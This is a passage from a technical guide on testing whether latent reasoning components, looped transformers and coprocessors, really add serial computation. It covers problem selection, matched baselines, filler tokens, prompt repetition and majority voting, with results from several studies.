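This protection applies to the worst case, but the problems in a test set are usually random. An AND gate with one false input outputs false whatever the other input is, so the output of a circuit 20 gates deep may depend on only the last three gates. More generally, He et al. note that a problem can be beyond every shallow circuit in the worst case even though a shallow circuit solves nearly all the instances a tester would draw. The A₅ word problem is safer because, on random lists, the best accuracy of any shallow circuit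 falls to chance, one in 60, as the lists grow. That guarantee must also rest on a conjecture, because an unconditional proof would settle whether TC⁰ is smaller than the class to which the A₅ word problem belongs.

| Task | Known parallel route | Random problems | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links in one permutation | About log₂ k rounds for k hops | Depend heavily on how the tester samples | 1 in N |
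| A₅ word problem | About log₂ n rounds for n items | Hard for any fixed depth, as n grows | 1 in 60 |
| Logic circuits and two-premise rules | None believed to exist | Often easier than they look | 1 in 2 |

A₅ seems the better starting point for most tests, with lists long enough that the base model fails even if it combines items in pairs. Circuits are a useful second task if the tester measures difficulty by the length of the chain of gates that affects the answer. Flipping the input at the start of that chain should change the final value.

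### A procedure for selecting problems

1. Measure the fast pass at each difficulty. The tester should first train the base model to answer directly on the same kind of problem, or it may fail only because the format is new. It should get several runs and learning rates. One ordinary 32-layer model in Sesodia and colleagues' study failed in all five runs at one learning rate and succeeded in four of five at a lower one.

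2. Choose levels where the fast pass fails. Its accuracy should be close to that of the best guess that ignores the intended reasoning. The tester should also keep some easy levels. If the fast pass cannot follow even one link, its failure at eight links is no evidence that it ran out of steps. Written reasoning should succeed at the chosen levels, to confirm that the problems are solvable with the information given.

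3. Hold out greater depths. A component that has learned a reusable step should be able to apply it more often than it did in training. For instance, Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, train on graph questions of three to six hops and test on seven to twelve, where models with similar scores in the training range diverge.

4. Vary the difficulty without changing the format. If harder problems have longer prompts, a model may fail because of the length, or succeed because it has more positions to work in. Sesodia and colleagues' prompts always list the same number of links in shuffled order, and only the hop count in the question changes. In A₅ problems, the tester can fill unused places with the rearrangement that leaves everything where it is.

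5. Check for shortcuts. A cheap test is to train a small model on part of each problem, for example without the starting item or with only the last few links. If it beats guessing, the answer is leaking. Another is to build matched pairs that differ only in a suspected cue.

Cheng and Zhang tested models on matched pairs of questions that ask which of two categories a starting point leads to. They had tried to remove surface cues, but the right category still tended to have fewer incoming links than the wrong one. In each pair, they pointed one or two irrelevant links at the right category in one version and at the wrong category in the other. Models that answered directly or after pause tokens had scored well at familiar depths, but their accuracy on the pairs depended strongly on where those links pointed. Moving the links barely affected the model trained to write out its reasoning. That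 model relied on a different cue, the number of links attached to the points one step from the start, which Cheng and Zhang needed a second set of pairs to find.

### Looped models on unseen depths

The most direct evidence that looping helps with unseen depths comes from small models trained from scratch. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) taught transformers made-up facts, each linking one entity to another by a relation. A question names a starting entity and a series of relations, and the model must give the final entity without writing out any intermediate steps. The facts are stored in the weights, not in the prompt.

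One experiment used 40,000 facts about 2,000 entities. The training data included every fact on its own, but 5% of the facts never appeared in a two-hop training question. The test used two-hop questions built from that 5%. A four-layer model that looped its layers twice learned to answer them after about 7,000 passes through the data, and one that looped them four times needed about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer model has as many layers in sequence as the two-loop model, but its accuracy stayed at zero.

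The ordinary model had enough depth for two hops, and Kohli and colleagues attribute its failure to where it stores facts. It could identify the intermediate entity, but training had never required it to store the held-out facts in its deeper layers, where it needed them for the second hop. A looped model runs the same layers again, so it can look up the second fact on a later pass. A tester who saw only the score of zero could easily mistake the failure for a limit on serial depth.

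The experiment on depth used 200 entities and 10 relations. Kohli and colleagues began training with single facts and two-hop questions, then added questions one hop longer each time accuracy on held-out questions reached 95%. With a four-layer block and eight loops, the model learned questions of up to 16 hops, and it generalised to 24 hops when given more loops at test time. The six-loop version learned up to 13 hops and reached 17 with extra loops. Without extra loops at test time, all the models did poorly on questions deeper than those they had trained on.

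That comparison mixes the effect of looping with that of training on harder questions, so they also trained several looped models on the same data, up to 12 hops. With more loops at test time, the six-loop model reached 14 hops and the eight-loop model reached 19. A model trained with a number of loops that varied between two and eight also reached 19. Adding loops eventually made the answers worse, which they call overthinking.

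The six- and eight-loop models learned one extra hop for roughly every two layers in their unrolled stack. This looks more like following relations one by one than combining them in pairs, although there are too few data points to be sure. Combining in pairs would also be harder here than in the eight-item exercise, because the network would have to compute where two relations lead from each of 200 entities.

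Results on an earlier version of the dataset were far more impressive, with models trained on up to 40 hops doing well even at 80. Kohli and colleagues checked these results with activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run into another to see whether the output changes accordingly. Replacing states near the end of the series of relations had by far the strongest effect, so the answers depended mostly on the later hops. When a relation can map several entities to the same one, different starting points gradually merge, and the last few relations almost determine the answer. They therefore rebuilt the dataset so that every relation was a permutation, which never merges two entities. The results up to 24 hops come from this version.

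Ordinary models with 8, 16 and 24 layers learned questions with more hops than the four-layer model did, but with fewer hops than looped models of the same unrolled depth. None of the ordinary models generalised to more hops than they were trained on. This supports the claim that looping helps more than the same number of separate layers, at least for small models on one artificial task. However, the comparison isn't fully matched, because the training schedule stopped adding hops once a model failed, so the ordinary models saw only shallower questions. The questions also got longer with every hop, so the failures at high hop counts may be partly due to unfamiliar lengths.

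## Building baselines with the same data, parameters and latent positions

Once a tester has problems that the fast pass fails, they need to choose what to compare the component with. The untouched base model is a poor baseline on its own. Coda-Forno and colleagues built three matched baselines for the coprocessor. Their study is a good example, partly because the matching is imperfect in ways that change what one can conclude.

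### The comparison with an untouched model

Liu and colleagues trained their coprocessor for 100,000 steps and compared the result with Gemma-2 2B without any extra training. The 10-point gain on GSM8K therefore includes any effect the same amount of extra training would have had on Gemma alone. The training text came from the two-trillion-token collection that Gemma had already learned from, so the coprocessor saw no new kind of text, but its training added roughly a tenth to the amount Gemma had already received. GSM8K accuracy kept rising during that training, which is consistent with either a component slowly learning to deliberate or a system that simply benefits from more training.

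Liu and colleagues did run one control on the same data, a version of Gemma with 32 pause tokens. It scored 22.4% on GSM8K, compared with 26.8% for 32 latent vectors and 21.4% for untouched Gemma. But the control predicted held-out text worse than untouched Gemma, with a perplexity of 11.63 compared with 10.96 (lower is better), so it was an easy baseline to beat.

Two of their other experiments come closer to a fair comparison. In one, they fine-tuned both plain Gemma and the coprocessor on the training problems of GSM8K and another mathematics benchmark, and the system with the coprocessor scored substantially higher. Both systems saw the same problems, but the coprocessor had already been trained for 100,000 steps. In the other, they trained the coprocessor with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The best LoRA version scored 24.0% with 32 latent vectors,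 achieving about half of the full coprocessor's gain. So a good part of the gain seems to depend on how many weights the training could adjust.

Comparisons with a frozen model are still common. *INTACT* (2026) describes a small encoder that reads a frozen model's hidden states and learns to reproduce the effect of early written reasoning steps. It improved accuracy over the frozen model on four base models. This shows that the encoder and its training together help, but crediting the latent reasoning also requires knowing the base model's score after training on the same data.

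### Three passes and two variants

Coda-Forno and colleagues rebuilt the coprocessor on GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and a Qwen-3 model (0.6 billion). They trained the GPT-2 systems on 40 billion tokens and the Qwen-3 systems on 8 billion, all from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. In three separate passes, the base model fills its cache, the coprocessor turns that cache into 16 latent vectors, and the base model uses the cache and the vectors to predict the next 16 tokens.

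During training, this happens at 64 random points in each text at once. Liu and colleagues had described a way to do everything in a single forward pass, but they published no code, and Coda-Forno and colleagues could not work out how it was possible. Coda-Forno and colleagues also suspected that a single pass would teach the base model to ignore the coprocessor, whose output is noise at the start of training. They used separate passes instead, which tripled the training time.

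They then changed the design in two ways. The joined-cache variant keeps the base model frozen but gives the coprocessor a wider channel. In Liu and colleagues' design, the latent vectors enter at the bottom of the base model, as if they were input tokens. In the joined-cache variant, the coprocessor's keys and values go directly into the base model's cache at every layer ℓ:

Kₗ = [Kₗ(base) ; Kₗ(coprocessor)]
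Vₗ = [Vₗ(base) ; Vₗ(coprocessor)]

The semicolon denotes concatenation, so each layer of the base model can attend to the matching layer of the coprocessor. The jointly trained variant uses the original input route but trains both networks, so the base model can learn to use the coprocessor's output.

Coda-Forno and colleagues predicted that both variants would beat the original design when all three used the same number of latent vectors. Both did, on average, across five multiple-choice benchmarks. But all three systems have a second network, so comparing them cannot show whether a second network is worth having.

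### What each baseline holds constant

| Baseline | Matches the dual system on | Still differs in |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining of the base model | Training tokens | No latent positions, half the weights |
| Base model with soft embeddings | Training tokens, number of latent positions | Half the weights, a shorter chain of layers |
| Single GPT-2 with 254 million parameters | Total weights | Trained from scratch as one network |

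The soft-embedding baseline builds on *Think before you speak* (2023), which introduced pause tokens. A one-billion-parameter model pretrained and fine-tuned with pause tokens beat a model with standard training on eight of nine tasks. The pause-token method repeats one trained vector, whereas Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a separate vector for each of the 16 slots. In both methods, the vectors stay the same from prompt to prompt, while a coprocessor can adapt its latent vectors to the problem.

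Soft embeddings also nearly match the compute used per answer. With a prompt of 100 tokens and 12 latent positions, the soft-embedding model runs 112 positions through its layers before it starts to answer. The dual system runs 124, because the coprocessor processes only the 12 latent positions and gets the prompt from the cache. The large differences that remain are that the coprocessor doubles the number of weights and raises the serial depth from L layers to about 2L.

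Even when the dual system and the continued-pretraining baseline train on the same number of tokens, the dual system uses several times as much training compute. For a text of 1,024 tokens with 64 insertion points, its three passes cover 1,024, then 64 × 16 = 1,024, then 64 × (16 + 16) = 2,048 positions, which is four times as many as ordinary pretraining on the same text. (An appendix gives the length as 512 tokens, which would make the ratio seven.)

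### Results against the baselines

The benchmark columns show averages over five multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. Systems with latent positions use 16 for these tests and 12 for GSM8K, where training follows Coconut's staged curriculum.

| System | GPT-2, five benchmarks | Qwen-3, five benchmarks | GPT-2, GSM8K | Qwen-3, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 47.5% | 40.7% | – | – |
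| Soft embeddings | 48.1% | 40.7% | 26.5% | 38.5% |
| Original coprocessor design | 44.8% | 42.8% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Joined caches | 46.3% | 47.2% | 12.0% | 24.0% |
| Joint training | 48.5% | 49.4% | 31.5% | 38.6% |

The GPT-2 results show most clearly how comparing a coprocessor with the untouched model can overstate its benefit. Coda-Forno and colleagues report that the original design raised the benchmark average by 2.0 points, apparently over the untouched checkpoint. But it scored 2.7 points below GPT-2 with continued pretraining, which reached 47.5%. If the first comparison was with the untouched checkpoint, that checkpoint scored about 42.8%. Adding latent positions to continued pretraining raised the score from 47.5% to 48.1%, and a second network with joint training raised it to 48.5%. The extra data therefore accounted for over four-fifths of the total improvement.

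The 2.7-point loss cannot be applied directly to Gemma. Two-thirds of it comes from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, where the original design trailed by 9.2 points. Educational web pages probably taught GPT-2 some science, and a frozen base model cannot store any of it. Gemma had already trained on the collection that Liu and colleagues used, so further training on it might have helped much less. Nobody seems to have run that baseline on Gemma, so the size of the coprocessor's own contribution there is unknown.

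On Qwen-3 the result is reversed, with joint training 8.7 points ahead of soft embeddings. Taken alone, this is the study's best result for the dual system, but the baseline was weak. It averaged 40.7% on five tests where random guessing would average about 37%. On HellaSwag, where guessing gets 25%, the continued-pretraining model scored 26.6%. Qwen-3 has about five times as many parameters as GPT-2, yet it scored almost seven points lower after continued pretraining. Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that continued pretraining lowered Qwen-3's accuracy, and attribute this to the heavy training it had already received.

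The damage does not fully explain the gap. Joint training also updated Qwen-3's weights on the same text, and that system still reached 49.4%. The coprocessor may have done useful computation, or it may have absorbed changes that would otherwise have overwritten what Qwen-3 already knew. The joined-cache variant may simply have avoided the damage because its base model stayed frozen. The score of the untouched Qwen-3 is missing. If it was above 49.4%, none of these systems improved on the model they started from, and the dual systems' scores only fell less.

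The pattern reverses again on GSM8K. On Qwen-3, the 8.7-point advantage shrinks to 0.1 points. On GPT-2, where the benchmarks showed almost no difference, joint training leads soft embeddings by five points. If the coprocessor's advantage came from deliberation, one would expect it to be larger on multi-step arithmetic than on common-sense questions, but on Qwen-3 it is smaller. The graph task does not distinguish the two methods, because both score between 97.7% and 99.5%.

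The five-point difference on GPT-2 is probably more than sampling noise, so it needs an explanation, but it is small next to the effect of the curriculum. The jointly trained GPT-2 system scored only 11.2% without the curriculum. A tester who gave the curriculum to the dual system but not to the baseline would have found a very large gain and credited it to the coprocessor.

The dual system has twice as many parameters, which could be the explanation. The baseline in Appendix E of the study should help test this. In their first version, Coda-Forno and colleagues asserted that a single model with the same total parameters would almost certainly do better. For the December 2025 revision, they trained one, a GPT-2 with 16 layers and 1,024-dimensional hidden states. With soft embeddings, it reached a lower perplexity than the jointly trained system.

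That result has two limitations. Coda-Forno and colleagues note that the coprocessor started from random weights and had to learn to work with an already trained base model, whereas the larger GPT-2 learned as one network from the beginning. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, starting from random weights lowered the coprocessor's GSM8K accuracy by at most 1.6 points, and by less than one point with 32 or fewer latent vectors. More importantly, the appendix reports only perplexity. In the same study, adding latent vectors kept lowering perplexity but did not improve GSM8K accuracy. Lower perplexity is therefore weak evidence of higher GSM8K accuracy, and the five-point gap has not been tested against a parameter-matched baseline.

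### Adding latent vectors

If latent vectors carry out steps of a calculation, harder problems should benefit from more of them. Countdown is a puzzle that lets a tester raise the difficulty without changing the format. Given the numbers 19, 36, 55 and 7 and the target 65, for example, a correct answer is 55 + 36 − 7 − 19. Coda-Forno and colleagues generated 262,144 training puzzles for each setting and tested on 1,024 new ones, with three, four or five numbers to combine. They estimate how many expressions there are for n numbers as

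Catalan(n − 1) × 2ⁿ⁻¹ × n!

where the Catalan number counts the ways to place the brackets. This gives 48 expressions for three numbers, 960 for four and 26,880 for five.

Accuracy fell sharply with each added number in every system. More latent vectors helped slightly up to eight. With four numbers, the jointly trained system was less accurate with 16 latent vectors (51.1%) than with eight. The dual systems stayed very close to the soft-embedding baseline throughout. On GSM8K, accuracy was roughly flat between 4 and 16 latent vectors, with dips at the higher counts. Qwen-3 showed no lasting benefit from more latent vectors on two other sets of arithmetic word problems either. On one of those, MultiArith, accuracy fell from about 28% with two latent vectors to under 20% with 16.

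Coconut behaves similarly. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) tests Coconut with 6, 9, 12, 15 and 21 latent thoughts on GSM8K-style problems. Accuracy stayed between 31.3% and 33.5% with no trend, although each added thought made the model slower.

These flat curves count against the idea that each latent vector adds a useful step of work. They are less informative about serial depth, because a coprocessor's depth stays the same however many latent vectors there are. Adding a fifth number to a Countdown problem also adds only one arithmetic operation but multiplies the possible expressions by 28, so the harder problems mainly test search. Coconut does gain depth with every thought, but most GSM8K problems need only a few steps, and six thoughts may be enough for the ones that GPT-2 can learn to solve.

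### Does the component mostly add compute?

On the five GPT-2 benchmarks and on GSM8K with Qwen-3, the second network appears to have added almost nothing to what the extra training and latent positions had already provided. This differs slightly from Coda-Forno and colleagues' conclusion that current dual designs mostly add compute, and do so inefficiently. If compute were the source of the gains, more of it should have produced more accuracy, and on these tasks it mostly didn't. On the GPT-2 benchmarks, the latent positions added only 0.6 points. Compared with soft embeddings, the coprocessor adds little compute per answer but many parameters and a lot of training compute.

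The compute explanation can also fit any gain after the fact, as Wang warns, unless it includes the prediction that a baseline with the same compute will catch up. Two results in Coda-Forno and colleagues' own data are hard to reconcile with this explanation. The curriculum nearly tripled GSM8K accuracy for the same architecture, and a penalty on similarity between latent vectors raised four-number Countdown accuracy by 11.5 points, again with the same number of positions.

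A result about coprocessors does not settle the question for designs that feed hidden states back into the model. Coconut scored 34.1% on GSM8K with a single GPT-2, more than the jointly trained system scored with two networks. In *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026), a Qwen3-8B model with pause tokens scored 33.7% on GSM8K, while Coconut on the same model and training data scored 76.1%. On a harder mathematics benchmark, the scores were 14.6% and 46.6%. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) used pause tokens in place of latent thoughts throughout training, and a three-billion-parameter model lost 11.3 points. Extra positions do not explain these gains. Extra passes through the layers might, since the pause-token baselines do not match the number of sequential steps.

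In the same work, an eight-billion-parameter model scored 61.6% with pause tokens and 45.3% with latent thoughts but without the final training stage. Badly made latent thoughts can be worse than meaningless tokens, so the failure of one design is weak evidence about latent reasoning in general.

### Why not everything can match

For a model that loops all its layers, training compute is roughly proportional to

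parameters × loops × training tokens

Doubling the loops doubles compute unless the tester halves either the parameters or the training data. *Parcae* (2026) uses both options. One set of experiments holds compute and parameters constant while the average number of loops rises from 2 to 12, so the models with more loops train on fewer tokens. Another set holds parameters and data constant and lets compute grow.

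The choice of baseline can change the result. In *CHASE* (2026), looped models predicted text better than ordinary models with the same number of distinct layers, but worse than ordinary models with the same compute, which had more layers and more parameters. On downstream tasks the two were much closer. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) compares models at equal training compute and finds that the task also matters. On questions that depend on stored facts, the ordinary model was best at every budget, and its lead generally grew with the number of loops. On reading comprehension, models with two or four loops did about as well as the ordinary model. This makes sense if storing facts requires weights, because looping adds none.

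Sometimes a tester can match several resources by redesigning both models. *SMELT* (2026) matches total parameters, compute per token and the size of the key-value cache as closely as possible. Looping uses extra compute, so the looped model has to be narrower or have fewer distinct layers. That also shrinks its parameter count and its cache, and the design has to compensate for both. The models are mixture-of-experts models, which hold many alternative feed-forward blocks and run only a few for each token, so they can gain parameters with little extra compute. Redesigning both models is practical only for someone training from scratch, and neither model is quite the one a developer would otherwise have built.

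### A procedure for choosing what to match

1. Match the data and the training schedule in every case, including the starting checkpoint and, if there is a curriculum, the rule for moving to the next stage. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) shows how easily this slips. Its own method and one version of Coconut both advance at 90% accuracy, but one measures accuracy on the final answer and the other on an intermediate prediction. It therefore also includes a control with the same curriculum and no continuous thoughts.

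2. Keep the untouched base model as a second reference. It is a poor baseline, but it shows whether the training did damage. If the matched baseline falls below it, as seems to have happened with Qwen-3, the tester should lower the learning rate or change the data mixture before comparing anything.

3. Match the resource that the decision depends on.

| Purpose of the test | Resource to match first |
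|---|---|
| Fitting a model into limited memory | Parameters, and cache size for long texts |
| Reducing the cost of each answer | Compute per answer |
| Spending a fixed training budget | Training compute |
| Finding out whether the content of latent vectors matters | Number of latent positions |
| Finding out whether feedback between steps matters | Number of passes in series |

4. Use two baselines when one cannot match both size and compute. *Closing the Loop* (2026) compares a looped model of 1.4 billion parameters with an ordinary one of the same size, and with an ordinary one of 3.9 billion that needs as much compute per answer as three loops. All three train on the same tokens. Even so, the looped model used about 1.4 times as much training compute as the larger baseline, and about four times as much as the smaller one. For added positions, *Thoughtbubbles* (2025) pairs an ordinary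 transformer of equal size with one that processes several copies of each input, so that it slightly exceeds the compute of the method under test.

5. Let the remaining mismatch favour the other side. To claim that a component helps, the baseline should have at least as much of every resource that could not be matched. To claim that it doesn't help, the component should have had more. Soft embeddings use half the weights of a dual system, so a tie is strong evidence against the coprocessor, while the five-point loss on GPT-2 is only weak evidence for it.

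6. Check that the larger baseline is actually stronger. In *Loop Before You Leap* (2026), a looped model with 97 million parameters scored 76.2% on a grammar test, and a 48-layer model with the same compute per answer scored 70.8%. The comparison was well planned, with a decision rule on public record before the final results came in. But training data was scarce, and the ordinary models got worse as they got deeper, although their training loss went down, which suggests overfitting. The shallowest of them scored 75.2%, so the looped model's lead over its best competitor was about one point, not more than five.

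7. Score the baselines on the task in dispute. For the coprocessor, the experiment still to run is a single GPT-2 of about 250 million parameters, with 12 soft embeddings and the full GSM8K curriculum. Both it and the coprocessor should start from pretrained weights. If the single model reaches 31.5%, parameters are enough to explain the five-point gap. If it stays near 26.5%, the second network is doing something that more weights in one network do not, and the extra serial depth becomes the next thing to match.

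## Comparing the component with filler tokens, repeated prompts and voting

Unlike the baselines in the previous section, three others need no training. They leave the weights unchanged and only lengthen or repeat the fast pass. A tester can put filler tokens (meaningless tokens such as dots) before the answer, give the prompt twice, or take a majority vote over many sampled answers.

| Baseline | What it adds | Rival explanation it tests |
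|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | Positions that carry no information about the problem | More room to compute in parallel |
| Repeated prompt | A second reading, with the whole prompt already in the cache | Better access to the prompt |
| Majority vote | Separate passes that share nothing but the final count | More applications of the same layers |

Filler tokens, repeated prompts and votes on direct answers add computation in parallel but don't lengthen the chain of layers. If a component beats all three on problems that need many serial steps, extra depth becomes a more plausible explanation, although the systems compared must still match in data and parameters.

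### Filler tokens

Filler tokens are a harder baseline to beat than they used to be. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks recount in *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) that replacing written reasoning with periods gave commercial models no benefit in 2023. In 2025, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reported that recent frontier models do better at mathematics with filler tokens or repeats of the problem before the answer, without training for it. Brauer and colleagues cite another of his results, in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts.

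Brauer and colleagues tested two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on four kinds of question that each require an intermediate result. The filler was dots, a count (1 2 3 4 5) or the alphabet. The prompt told the models to answer immediately and included five solved examples with the same filler. The table shows accuracy without filler and with the best or a typical good filler.

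| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Two-fact addition | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Two-step letter task | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

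Kimi K2 received slightly easier equations. On one-fact addition, the three fillers worked about equally well, while scrambled versions levelled off about 10 points lower. A third model, Qwen 3 480B, gained four points on the letter task but nothing on addition, so not every large model benefits.

Filler before the question gave no gain. A token cannot attend to later tokens, so filler placed there has no access to the question. This suggests that the gain comes from computation on the question, not simply from a longer prompt.

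Brauer and colleagues then decoded each layer's hidden states at the filler positions with the logit lens, which applies the output matrix W to them. In two-fact addition, the first number was readable at early filler positions, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek answered wrongly, both numbers were still readable but the sum was missing. An automated pipeline that was not given the correct intermediate results could usually recover them. With Claude Sonnet as the final judge, the pipeline's first two guesses contained them in 82% to 94% of correctly answered problems.

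To check that the answers depended on these states, they copied the keys and values at the filler positions from one problem into another. On one-fact addition with 100 dots, the first problem's answer rose from about 96th to 11th among possible next tokens and became the output in 13% of cases. On two-fact addition with 50 dots, copying only the 12 positions where the first number was readable produced 93% of the effect of copying all 53, and the other 41 had little effect.

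A model can therefore use filler tokens for intermediate computation, but apparently not to carry out a longer chain of steps. On the equations, the intermediate values appeared across the dots in the same order of layers as in a fast pass without filler. When DeepSeek wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the place where it was written. The filler run looks more like a fast pass spread over extra positions than a step-by-step derivation, which fits the theory that filler adds no serial steps. Brauer and colleagues caution that this is a visual comparison on one task.

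So outperforming filler tokens is a demanding test for a component, at least when the base model can use filler. A component that only matches filler may still compute something. For example, if a coprocessor's latent vectors hold the value 17, and a row of dots lets the base model hold 17 too, the two systems may score the same. The tie is evidence that the component is unnecessary, but it doesn't show what the component does.

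### Choosing filler that makes a fair control

The right filler depends on the model. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 frontier models on arithmetic and four-digit multiplication. Counting from 1 to 100 raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.8% to 57.0% on arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplication, but had no effect on Qwen3-235B on either task. A list of animal names lowered Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy from 90.6% to zero because the model abandoned the short answer format. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found gains of up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice tests, but more than 64 copies of the padding token severely hurt performance in all but one of its models. A tester should therefore try several types and lengths of filler on separate practice problems. Otherwise,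 the component may score higher only because the filler disrupted the base model.

Filler can raise accuracy without computing anything about the question. Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems without solved examples, and counting filler raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. When they blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, accuracy was still 60.7%. The blocked filler had no access to the problem, so it must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the answer position distributed its attention. If filler matches a component's accuracy, blocking the filler in this way shows whether the match depends on computation about the problem.

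The tester also has to check that the model is not reasoning in words. Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to gain 30 points on arithmetic, but when asked to produce the filler itself, it wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of outputs. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those outputs, which probably left the easier problems. With Opus 4.5, they could prevent written reasoning by supplying the filler and the start of the answer.

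A baseline that uses untrained filler tokens is also at a disadvantage against a trained component. The soft embeddings described in the previous section are the trained equivalent of filler tokens. *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) goes further and trains a model to generate sequences of reserved tokens in place of written reasoning, which makes those tokens a deliberation component themselves.

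### The prompt given twice

When a prompt lists the answer options first, the model processes them before it reaches the question. Repeating the prompt fixes this, because tokens in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested repetition on seven models in early 2025. When the models did not write out their reasoning, repetition gave a significant gain in 47 of 70 comparisons and a significant loss in none. The gains were larger when the options came first. On a task designed to show the effect, naming the 25th of 50 listed names, repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21.3% to 97.3%.

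Padding the prompt with periods to the same length did not help, so extra positions alone do not explain the gains from repeating the prompt. When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, repetition made no significant difference in 22 of 28 comparisons. They expected this because written reasoning often begins by restating the question.

*Asking Again and Again* (2024) repeated only the question, on three question-answering datasets, and found that this neither helped nor hurt. This result would fit the same explanation if the benefit comes from processing the rest of the prompt again when the question is already in the context.

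Like a second copy of the prompt, a coprocessor can use the whole prompt from its first position, because it starts after the prompt is in the cache. If repeating the prompt produces the same gain, the coprocessor may only be making up for the fact that the base model processes early parts of the prompt without seeing later ones. Looping doesn't give this advantage, because each position in a looped model still can't attend to later positions.

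### Voting and the problems it makes worse

A majority vote tests whether a component does more than strengthen the answer that the fast pass already favours. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each sample is independently right with probability p. A vote of five is right if at least three samples are:

P(vote is right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The vote is right 68.3% of the time when the fast pass is right 60% of the time, but only 31.7% when the fast pass is right 40% of the time. Voting therefore lowers accuracy on problems that the fast pass usually gets wrong, which makes those problems the informative ones. A component that solves them reliably is doing something other than voting.

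With more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that a large enough vote almost always finds the right answer if the fast pass gives it a higher probability than any other answer, even if that probability is far below one half. If a wrong answer is the most probable, a large vote tends to pick that one instead.

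If the answer is a single token, the tester does not need to sample. The softmax gives the probability of every answer, and a vote over a very large number of samples would pick the most probable one. Voting becomes a separate baseline only if the passes differ, for instance because the tester changes the solved examples in the prompt, shuffles the options or trains several copies of the matched baseline.

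Samples of written reasoning differ without any such changes, and voting over them can raise accuracy substantially. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an experiment in which voting raised GSM8K accuracy by 17.9 points, about as much as Coconut gained over plain GPT-2, though on a different model.

The number of votes should be chosen so that voting uses as much compute as the component. A model that loops its whole stack four times uses about as much compute as four fast passes. A coprocessor with 12 latent vectors uses little more than one pass over a long prompt, so even a vote of three usually gives the baseline more compute.

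### Correlated errors

The 68.3% figure applies when every problem is equally hard. Suppose instead that the fast pass is right 90% of the time on half the problems and 30% on the other half. Its average accuracy is still 60%, but a vote of five is right 99.1% of the time on the first half and 16.3% on the second. Voting therefore lowers average accuracy from 60% to 57.7%.

The samples for any one problem are still independent here. Across the whole test they are correlated, because one wrong sample is a sign of a hard problem, on which the others are probably wrong too. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the effective number of votes as

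N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of attempts and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts. In this example ρ is 0.375, so five attempts count as two, and no number of attempts can count as more than 2.7. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the corresponding limit from the variance of the share of right votes, which stops shrinking as voters join. Both formulas describe how much that share varies. Whether the vote helps still depends on which problems the fast pass gets wrong.

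Real models often share mistakes in this way. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a vote over three runs of Gemini scored 77.4, below the 78.5 of a single plain call, because the runs misread the same scenes in the same way. Voting across different models does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

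Deliberation can make a model's wrong answers more consistent. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, turned a reasoning mode on and off in the same models. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. Greater consistency is therefore not evidence that a component computed its answers correctly. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting hurt small models on most of the problems in a hard science benchmark, because when a model's most common answer is wrong, more samples only make that answer more likely to win.

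### How much of debate is voting

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers, revise their own over a few rounds and then vote. The final vote could raise accuracy even if the discussion did nothing, so the baselines should include a vote without discussion.

Choi and colleagues separated the effects of debate and voting by running five copies of a model on seven benchmarks. They compared a vote on the copies' first answers with three forms of debate, each run for two, three and five rounds.

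| Model | One answer | Best debate average | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

On average, the vote scored higher than every form of debate, with a third as many answers as even a two-round debate. On Qwen, six of the nine debate averages were lower than the average for a single answer, although Choi and colleagues write that debate consistently outperforms a single answer. The vote's lead on Qwen comes entirely from simple arithmetic, where it scored 99% and the form of debate with the best overall average scored 76%. Both averaged about 73% on the other six benchmarks. On Llama, the vote still leads when arithmetic is excluded.

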